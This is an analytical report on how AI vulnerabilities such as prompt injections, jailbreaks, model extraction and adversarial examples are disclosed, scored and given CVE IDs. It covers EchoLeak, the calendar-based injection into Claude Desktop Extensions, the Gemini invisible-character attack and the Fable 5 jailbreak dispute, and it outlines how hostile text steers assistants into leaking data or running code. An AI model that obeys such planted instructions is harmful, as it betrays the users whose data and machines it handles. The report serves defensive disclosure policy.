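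This record is much fuller than Microsoft's. GitLab listed three ranges of affected versions, named the release that fixed each range, told customers to upgrade and credited the researcher who reported the flaw. Customers who run GitLab on their own servers needed this information. But GitLab reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the record ten months later, which suggests that long delays are not limited to AI services hosted by their suppliers.

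GitLab classified the flaw as CWE-1427, a weakness type written for language models. CERT.dk's *CWE-1427* defines this type as a product building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. That is also a fair description of EchoLeak, but Microsoft chose other types for it. Microsoft also used the command-injection type for another Copilot flaw, according to Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service. A few months before using CWE-1427, GitLab had put another prompt-injection flaw under a type for badly encoded output, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-4099* (2024) shows.

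| Flaw | Record published | Weakness type chosen by the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-4099, GitLab | September 2024 | CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping of output |
| CVE-2024-3303, GitLab | February 2025 | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting |
| CVE-2025-32711, EchoLeak | June 2025 | First CWE-77, command injection; by February 2026 CWE-74, injection in general |

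A developer who searched for CWE-1427 to learn from other people's mistakes would find the second flaw in the table but miss the other two. GitLab's more precise choice did not reach every database. In August 2025, NIST's analysts gave the same flaw a code meaning "insufficient information", according to a copy of the NVD's history in yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303*. *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the type as "Unavailable / Other".

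The older types may also point developers towards the wrong repair. CWE-74 and CWE-77 concern special elements, such as a punctuation mark that ends a command, which a program should remove or make harmless. The EchoLeak email worked through ordinary prose, and a filter cannot remove every sentence that a model might treat as a request. CWE-1427 describes the problem better, but its title still refers to "improper neutralization", which implies that a proper way to neutralise the input exists.

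### Reports that vendors declined

In February 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's AI model Claude to other programs on a user's computer. The attacker put instructions in a Google Calendar event. When the user asked Claude to check recent events and "take care of it", Claude treated this as permission to carry out the instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The attacker could then run any code on the user's machine, whereas EchoLeak could only leak data.

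Anthropic declined to act, saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is a developer's account of which attackers and attacks a product should withstand. *On the Threat Model* (Filae, 2026), an essay on the dispute, reproduces more of the company's reasoning, which is that the feature is a local development tool that works within the user's own environment. On this view, users who install powerful extensions accept what those extensions can do. PyTorch's maintainers take a similar position on users who load a stranger's model without protection.

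LayerX argued that users had not knowingly accepted this risk. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the company objected that the extensions run with full system privileges and that Claude can, without the user's awareness or consent, pass material from a low-risk source, such as a calendar, to a tool that runs code. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

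LayerX has the better case under the CVE definition. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation is not part of the user's environment, and most people would assume an implicit policy that invitations cannot run programs. Anthropic's position is easier to understand as a judgment about the remedy. The calendar connector and the code-running tool both worked as their developers intended, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. Anthropic could have restricted what Claude may do after processing outside text, but this would have made the extensions less useful.

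Another report about the same product line had a different outcome. Koi Security found that three of Anthropic's own extensions were open to prompt injection, and Anthropic's bug bounty programme verified the report as high severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. The extensions did not clean their input before using it in commands, which is a common coding error with a well-known fix.

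Google refused a report about its assistant Gemini on other grounds. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail had shown that Gemini processes characters invisible to a human reader, so an attacker can hide text in an email or calendar invitation. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning tricking a person, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. That left users responsible for spotting a deception that relies on text they can't see. Markopoulos objects in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* (vict0ni) that users trust Gemini as a personal assistant, and what it reports about a meeting can differ from what the calendar displays. FireTail also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, which suggests that Google could have blocked at least this route.

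Microsoft has also refused reports. John Russell, a security engineer, reported four problems in Copilot, including prompt injections that exposed its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a way to run commands in its sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain such activity. Microsoft closed the cases and told him the issues "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion, a security blog. TecnetOne, a technology company, describes the dispute as being over whether such behaviour is a security flaw or a known limitation of language models. The most likely difference from EchoLeak is that Russell's findings did not show an outsider reaching another person's data.

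Severity does not explain which reports suppliers accepted, since the LayerX attack did more damage than EchoLeak. Suppliers seem more willing to accept a report when an outsider crosses a boundary the supplier had promised to maintain and an engineer can close the route. A Root can overrule a supplier's refusal, but somebody has to pursue the matter. A review that used CVE records to measure how common prompt injection is would therefore undercount it and miss the cases that fit the standards worst.

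### EchoLeak and the five assumptions

EchoLeak affected an identifiable product, but not an identifiable version. Microsoft runs one current service for its customers and changes it without their involvement, so an administrator had no version number to check. GitLab's flaw fits the assumption better, although a version number may be less informative for an AI product than for PyTorch. In *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, researchers at the security company Tenable had to name the version of the chat extension, the code editor, the operating system and the model they had used, Claude Sonnet 4. If a supplier replaces the model, the same version of the extension could behave differently.

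Tenable also could not reproduce its injection on every attempt, which its researchers attributed to randomness in the model or to other protections. EchoLeak's success depended on what the employee asked as well, because Copilot had to retrieve the email before the model could follow it. Aim could still demonstrate the attack well enough to convince Microsoft. Testing the repair is harder, because an email that fails every time might succeed if an attacker reworded it.

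The breach of a security property was clear, as it had been for PyTorch. The disputed reports show that prompt injection does not always involve such a clear breach. If an attack produces a misleading summary or leaks a system prompt, people can reasonably disagree about whether it has broken confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Publication helped customers much less than it had helped PyTorch's users, who could install version 2.6.0. It mainly benefited other suppliers and organisations deciding whether to buy an AI assistant. Gruss told Goldman that Aim hoped other vendors with similar weaknesses "will wake up". The usual tools for ranking vulnerabilities don't reflect whether customers can fix them. An automated forecast that GCVE reproduces, dated November 2026, gives EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of showing exploitation activity within 30 days, about 17 times the June figure for the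 PyTorch flaw. The forecast may reflect attempts that no longer work, but a security team that sorted its work by these figures would still put EchoLeak, which it could do nothing about, above the PyTorch flaw, which it could fix with an upgrade.

The remaining assumption is that the supplier can fix the flaw. Microsoft stopped the attack that Aim reported. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that removed some kinds of links and images from outside content. They also describe reported options to limit Copilot's use of external communications. These measures restrict what can enter and leave the model, but the model still cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

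### Whether a fix closes one route or the weakness

SQL injection, an older flaw, can be completely repaired. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. On a badly written website, an attacker can type SQL commands into a form, and the program will pass them to the database as if the developer had written them. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains. This protects the query against new injection attacks as well as known ones.

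The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting the same for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions that a developer could enforce. It only predicts the next token. Existing defences try to detect attacks, train the model to prefer some instructions, or mark which text is data, and he thought there was a good chance that none would ever fully prevent prompt injection.

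He preferred to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair a conventional one, but he argued that with a language model they should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage through ordinary code. One rule, which he took from an online discussion involving Willison, is that a model processing a person's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Copilot could not have searched company files while a stranger's email was in its input, though it would also have been less useful to someone who wanted to answer the email.

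Others are less pessimistic. Gruss also blamed the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but compared it to design flaws of the 1990s and thought a redesign could separate the two more clearly. Reddy and Gujral believe strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak, and suggest wrapping outside content in tags that tell the model not to obey it. David C accepted that tags can help, but only by making an attack harder. His argument is stronger, because the model processes the tags as part of the same text stream.

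Copilot's history also supports him. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that also began with an email and stole inbox data, though the user had to click on a link. Its finder reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later, Aim found EchoLeak, which needed no click. More leaks followed after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. In January 2026 it patched Reprompt, which, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, affected the consumer version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise customers. The security company Varonis found two more. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), and CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* covers SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). Security Buzz's *GitLab's AI Vulnerability Highlights the Dark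 Side of Prompt Injection* reports that GitLab has also had to patch another prompt injection, CVE-2025-6945.

The later attacks took different routes, so they don't show that the EchoLeak fix failed. They also don't make its CVE ID pointless, because CNAs have never waited for a cure to a whole type of weakness before numbering one instance of it. For decades, programmers have introduced buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and each one found can still get its own number. These numbers serve as shared references and let researchers see how often the same type of weakness returns.

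Precise names can also lead to broader defences. Ravia pointed out that "buffer overflow" covers a family of flaws, but that people had to single out one of them, the stack overflow, before they could develop the stack canary, which defeats most attacks of that type. He proposed "LLM scope violation" as a similarly narrow term for cases like EchoLeak, in which untrusted text directs a model to private data. The term might help someone design a comparable safeguard, though nobody has yet shown that one exists.

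The main risk of giving a CVE number to a single attack route is that customers may think the whole problem is fixed. In the scoring data for EchoLeak, Microsoft marked the remedy as an official fix. This is accurate for the route Aim reported, but a customer could read it as they would for PyTorch and conclude that emails can no longer manipulate Copilot. David C advised organisations to treat prompt injection as a continuing risk, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk. Microsoft could have included such a warning without any change to the standards, because the description in a CVE record is free text.

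Flaws are harder to number when there is no single attack route to close, as with Claude Desktop Extensions. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions, and each new one may offer another way to connect hostile text to a powerful tool. A CNA can't easily count flaws by their fixes when the supplier has no fix in mind, so it would probably assign a single ID. That record would warn users about the product's design, and they could then remove the extensions that run code or deny Claude access to their calendars.

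## Claude Fable 5 and the reporting of jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user gets around the developer's restrictions, whereas a prompt injection comes from an outsider. Anyone a jailbreak harms is likely to be someone other than the user. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in response to one reported jailbreak, three days after their release, and Anthropic shut both off for all customers. The finders, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

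### Amazon's report and the 12 June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public, and its protections include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers.

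Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), a reconstruction of events for Fortune, says Amazon promptly notified Anthropic.

Coordinated disclosure also starts with a private report, and it would then have given Anthropic time to test the finding and change its safeguards before publication. Neither Anthropic nor Fortune gives the date of Amazon's report, the channel Amazon used or any deadline Amazon set. If the testing came after the release, as Herrera and Nolan report, Anthropic had at most three days before the government acted.

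On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but not what they told them.

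Involving a third party is compatible with coordinated disclosure. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at a US software institute, has accepted reports from finders and arranged fixes with the affected suppliers. But a coordinator gives the supplier the technical details and time to fix the flaw. Finders traditionally waited a few months before publishing, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an essay by two researchers who have found jailbreaks themselves.

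The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but Herrera and Nolan's source says the demand came without warning. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and no public record of the calls shows which is correct.

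The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, the Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, as News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

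That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. A supplier cannot confirm that it has fixed a problem if it has to guess what the problem is. The government has not published its assessment, and it is unclear whether CAISI, NIST's AI centre, had examined Amazon's report before its parent department issued the order.

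### Disagreement over what Amazon had found

In its first statement, Anthropic said the demonstration involved a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The statement did not mention the exploit code. In a later post, the company mentioned it and said every other model it had tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. Anthropic is the only source for these comparisons.

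Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she denied that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards. She thought they had shown ordinary defensive work, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful to defenders. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called for the government to rescind the order. Their support is weaker evidence about the finding itself, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report.

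The administration objected partly to how Anthropic responded to the finding. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Disclosure practice could have helped here, since it requires a supplier to acknowledge a report, investigate it and tell the finder what it will do, but it would not have settled whether this jailbreak justified withdrawing a product.

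### How Anthropic restored access

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on 16 June without agreement. A press report quoted by Willison suggested the outcome of the dispute might depend on an "attitude fix" if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter quoted by News Anyway, the Commerce Secretary said officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented". The quoted text does not include the standard the models had to meet.

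Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier contributed to the government's decision.

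The post announcing Fable 5's return serves partly as a security advisory. It credits Amazon's researchers with the finding, outlines its effect and describes the remedy. But it gives no CVE ID or severity score, so other developers and officials have no standard way to refer to the finding. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to describe a jailbreak's severity and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

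### Why jailbreaks fit the standards badly

Jailbreaks fit poorly with the Senate bill's definition because a person who jailbreaks Fable 5 is usually an authorised user. The harm comes later, if that person uses the model's answer to attack someone else. The standards were designed for weaknesses that harm a product's owners or users, but a jailbreak can leave them unaffected.

A jailbreak violates a usage policy, and each developer writes its own. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it considers probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June got answers only to requests within that margin. A developer with a narrower margin might allow the same answers, so getting them would not count as a jailbreak. A database that only counted jailbreaks could therefore make the more cautious developer look less secure. The "AI flaw"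 definition in H.R. 9333 would probably cover these cases, but it would not remove this distortion.

Context makes the policy harder to apply. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic points out that security professionals routinely do things an attacker would do, such as gaining access through unexpected means. A legitimate request differs from an attack in who is asking and whether they have permission, which a model often cannot check. PyTorch's maintainers, by contrast, could recognise their flaw without knowing anything about the person who loaded the file.

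A jailbreak may also work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a developer can usually report only how often a fix succeeds. If a fix stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fix that stops nearly all attempts is therefore different from PyTorch's repair, which closed the reported route for everyone who upgraded. The 63% figure is not an estimate for Fable 5, because attempts by one person are unlikely to be independent, Anthropic monitors for misuse, and it says the few answers that get past the new classifier may lack the detail an attacker needs.

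Some jailbreaks transfer, meaning that they work on several developers' models. Transfer is separate from universality, in which one technique defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The CVE Program's counting rules offer only limited help in deciding how many IDs to assign. A CNA might assign three IDs if three developers each need their own fix for one technique, but only one if a single new classifier stops a hundred variations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so the counting method could greatly affect the total number of IDs.

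Publishing a jailbreak can help people who want to misuse the model more than it helps defenders. Fable 5's users have no patch to install, and the eventual victims may not use the model at all, while anyone may be able to copy a published technique. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this by giving a jailbreak the maximum score for discoverability once it is public. The usual argument for publishing ordinary software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic accepts, applies to a jailbreak only if the developer can block it first or the finder can warn people without revealing how it works.

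### The case for adapting disclosure anyway

Developers need outsiders to report jailbreaks because their own testers will not find them all. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every system it had examined could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Protection varied between companies, which suggests that developers can make jailbreaks harder even if they cannot eliminate them.

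Earlier that year the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC had published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far software practice could help. It used the term "safeguard bypass", which covers jailbreaks, and distinguished bounty programmes, which reward finders, from disclosure programmes. According to Professional Security, a trade publication, its suggestions drew on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and on AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

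Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the post broadly welcomed such programmes, which could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage researchers to report responsibly. The two bodies advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique ID. Unique IDs provide the useful part of the CVE system without requiring anyone to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. But an ID that only one company uses would not help a second company recognise the same technique.

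The NCSC and AISI also warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Their post supports adapting disclosure practice but leaves the hardest questions open: how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle attacks that transfer, and how public the programmes should be.

Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, since Anthropic produced its new classifier in less than three weeks. But the company was under unusual pressure, and the finding was narrow.

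### What developers accept, and on what terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared developers' programmes in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The terms varied by subject.

| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope | Who may take part | What finders may disclose | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without consent, even after a fix | Bounty |
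| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without consent | Bounty |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cyber | Anyone | Findings, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic | None |
| Disclosure programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None for jailbreaks |

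Anthropic launched the Fable 5 programme after the suspension, and it is the closest of these to coordinated disclosure. Finders may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, which the agreements for the two weapons bounties do not clearly allow. But the programme pays nothing, so someone who wants both a reward and the freedom to publish cannot get them from the same programme.

There are good reasons to keep a method for extracting weapons instructions secret, at least until the developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that the agreements also cover resolved findings and have no end date. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and notify governments and other developers at any time. This seems a reasonable compromise, because finders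 can warn that a model had a serious weakness without revealing how to exploit it.

They also object that developers grade reports against criteria that finders cannot see. A developer that has advertised its safeguards has a reason to understate the severity of a successful attack, and one that fears lawsuits may prefer not to create a record of the problem. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, says that companies listen to it but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide alone when to act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, acting as an individual, emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that its model had given guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Both men have an interest in better treatment for finders, but their experience is also some of the little public evidence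 of how developers handle reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

Developers can also share jailbreaks among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum had set up a "first-of-its-kind information-sharing mechanism". Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an agreement through which members can exchange data on jailbreaks and ways to counter them.

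This arrangement helps with two of the features that make jailbreaks awkward to report. A company can warn competitors about a technique that may work on their models without informing people who would misuse it. The members also don't need to agree on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The arrangement could make up for a restrictive bounty agreement, if the company that received the report passed it on.

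The finder would have no way of knowing whether that had happened, because outsiders cannot see how many jailbreaks members share, how quickly they share them or whether the recipients fix anything. In the Fable 5 case, for example, Amazon and Anthropic are both members, but the reports by Axios and Fortune and Anthropic's own posts do not mention the Forum. The public therefore cannot tell whether Amazon used the channel, or whether Anthropic used it to alert the others. Membership is also limited, since the six do not include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic found could reproduce Amazon's results.

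Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. That would give more information to officials, but not to researchers or customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. In the longer term, they want an independent body, modelled on CERT/CC, to take reports from anyone and alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it receives, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. These figures would let outsiders compare developers without revealing how to repeat an attack, but only if the developers agreed to take part and to count jailbreaks in the same way.

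## Flaws in the trained model, from a copied email filter to poisoned weights

Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak by changing a classifier outside the model. Such a fix may not be possible when the weakness lies in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. People have tried to report weaknesses in what a model has learned since at least March 2020, when two notices appeared eleven days apart. One concerned a single company's email filter and had a CVE ID, while the other concerned a method that developers use to train most neural networks and had none.

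### The copied email filter

Proofpoint sells software that screens organisations' email. One of its engines used machine learning to score messages as possible spam, and the software wrote scoring details into each message's header, the technical information sent with an email. At the DerbyCon security conference, Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed that an outsider could use those scores to build a copy of the filter. They released their code and the scores they had collected in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019).

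An attacker first needs many emails with their scores. One way to get them was to email nonexistent addresses at a Proofpoint customer, because some customers' mail servers returned such messages with the scores still in the header. The attacker then trains a model to predict the scores from the text. This copy of the filter shows which words earn a good score, and the attacker can experiment on it without alerting anyone. Finally, the attacker writes a malicious email using those words and sends it through the real filter. An entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), describes the researchers evading the live system this way.

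The resulting record, CVE-2019-20634, describes the problem poorly. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a". Its free text names Proofpoint Email Protection but gives a date, 8 September 2019, instead of a version number. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies the weakness as "incorrect comparison", although the engine scored emails as its developers intended and the problem was that it revealed the scores to outsiders.

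Customers could still act on the notice, mainly because of the supplier's own advisory. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that every version of the product was affected and recommended rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reached a server that might return it. Customers could also remove the scores from the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

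Proofpoint disputed how much the attack could achieve, saying it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a newer engine that scored mail differently for each recipient. It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10. That rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked scores but not the malicious email the leak might help deliver. Neither of the recommended measures changed the model or could take back copies already made.

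### A notice about a whole class of classifiers

CERT/CC's notice, VU#425163, covers classifiers trained by gradient descent. A classifier assigns a label *y* (such as "stop sign") to an input *x* (such as a photograph). Its answer depends on many parameters, θ, and a loss function measures how wrong its answers are. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts θ slightly to reduce the average loss, until the classifier works well enough.

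The attacker looks for a second input, *x′*, that differs from *x* by less than a small amount ε but gets a different label, often one the attacker has chosen. With full access to the model, the attacker can find it by much the same calculation, holding the parameters fixed and changing the input. Less access generally means more work. CERT/CC put the effort in known cases at between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Its examples include audio that a speech recogniser transcribes as words the attacker chose, spectacle frames that make a face recogniser identify the wrong person, and stickers on a closed test road that made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

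CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary layers of protection around the model and adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated inputs to the training data. Adversarial training makes an attack considerably harder but not impossible. Other proposed defences, such as cleaning up the input before the model processes it, failed against attackers who knew about them.

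Developers could use this advice, but customers would have had trouble telling whether it applied to anything they owned, because suppliers seldom disclose how they train their models. CERT/CC did not notify or list any suppliers, and it left the severity fields blank. An administrator comparing the notice with a list of installed software would have found no match.

### What CVE IDs for algorithms and models would have meant in 2020

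*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) presents a thought experiment about what would follow if such flaws did receive CVE IDs, treating learning algorithms and individual trained models separately. Three of the four people who wrote the notice worked on the paper. They presented it at a security workshop in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and were thinking mainly of image classifiers.

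Under the CVE rules of the time, they thought VU#425163 deserved an ID. A weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5 already had one, which set a precedent. The rules prescribed a single ID when nobody could use a function securely, so one ID would have covered every system trained by gradient descent. Ownership was harder to settle because nobody owns gradient descent, whereas a standards body maintains the MD5 specification and can act as its supplier. The security policy was also unclear. They suggested that an acceptable error rate might count as one, because an attacker can push errors above it by feeding in inputs that would normally be rare.

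Several of CERT/CC's own analysts still thought the problem belonged in a list of weakness types such as the CWE. One of their reasons was that many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID within a set time, and this problem had no fix. The team made no recommendation.

They were more definite about the practical effects of giving an algorithm an ID. Academics had published more than 1,900 papers on attacking and defending machine learning since 2014, and the people doing this work would now count as vulnerability researchers. Coordination would be difficult because no list showed which products used which algorithm. Disclosure would cause arguments because these academics normally published without first warning a supplier. At the response stage, a scanner could not detect how a supplier had trained its model, so users might never match the ID to a real system. Some owners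 might at least reconsider whether they needed the system, or isolate it better.

Spring and colleagues also tried to score the flaw with CVSS and got the maximum score of 10.0, because the worst case for an algorithm in general use includes a car crash. They suspected the scoring system was at fault.

A trained model is a better candidate for a CVE ID than an algorithm is, because it has a version and may stay in use for years. The team's example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that stopped two well-known image models from detecting its wearer. The hypothetical record, nicknamed "CVE-tee", could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, since a pattern of heat is harder to make than a printed shirt. But an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool any trained model then available, so every release would have had at least one open CVE ID. The team feared that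 researchers would stop sharing models if they saw an ID as a mark against their work. The team expected at most several hundred such IDs a year.

Some of this is now out of date. People who find AI flaws now often tell the developer first, as Aim did with EchoLeak and Amazon did with Fable 5. The CWE had one entry on attacks of this kind in 2020 and has since added others, including one for prompt injection that GitLab used. The AI Vulnerability Database, which assigns its own IDs, had 40 public entries for 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

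The estimate of several hundred IDs a year may also be too low. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a database from the security company Protect AI that had flagged 16,977 models by January 2026. These are not 16,977 separate flaws, and many of the models may have been flagged for malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, which the 2020 team considered an ordinary software problem. The figure does show how quickly a list can grow when it counts each model separately. The basic question was still open in 2025, when two researchers from RAND, a US research institute, spoke on *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities* at a conference of the CVE Program and FIRST (Kian and Ferguson, 2025).

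### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

The chip company NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models and the software to run them, argued in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (2025) that models should almost never get CVE IDs. A file of weights does nothing until a framework loads it and an application gives it an input. The software around the model controls who may query it, how often, and how much of the answer they see. On this view, the exploitable flaw is in that software and should be patched there.

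NVIDIA compares the situation to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly, but the flaw is in the website that let the attacker send them.

NVIDIA proposes that anyone considering an ID for a model ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. The company's answer to both is nearly always no, because anyone with unrestricted access can copy, probe or mislead any model. Users would then learn from an ID only that models are open to a known kind of attack.

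Both 2020 notices support this position. CVE-2019-20634 was useful because it led customers to a product whose settings they could change. An ID for the model inside that product would have led them to something they couldn't inspect or repair. If every classifier covered by VU#425163 had its own ID, thousands of records would repeat the same fact, and staff with deadlines for fixing CVE-numbered flaws would have to process them all. NVIDIA's rule also gives the right result for malicious code in a model file, as in the PyTorch case, where the faulty code was in the framework.

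The answer to the first question depends on how one describes the model's function. A language model hardly ever fails if its function is to predict likely text, but it can predict text very well and still fail badly if its function is to help customers without revealing other people's data. NVIDIA also relies on only the first half of the CVE definition. A CNA that gave weight to the second half, which covers violations of a security policy, could reach a different answer.

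### Memorised data and misleading inputs

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data, or get the model to reproduce the record. NVIDIA regards this as expected behaviour that the surrounding system should control by monitoring queries or using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can influence the result.

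That argument works for a model that a supplier runs on its own servers. It is much weaker for an open model, whose weights anyone can download and query without supervision. Developers also usually apply differential privacy during training, which changes the model itself. Suppose a hospital releases a model that will reproduce one patient's notes. The whole class of models tends to memorise, but this particular model contains those notes, and people could use an ID to identify which file to delete. The answer to NVIDIA's second question should therefore be yes. Publishing the record might still do harm, because curious people could use it to find the notes, and the patient could not prevent this by installing a patch.

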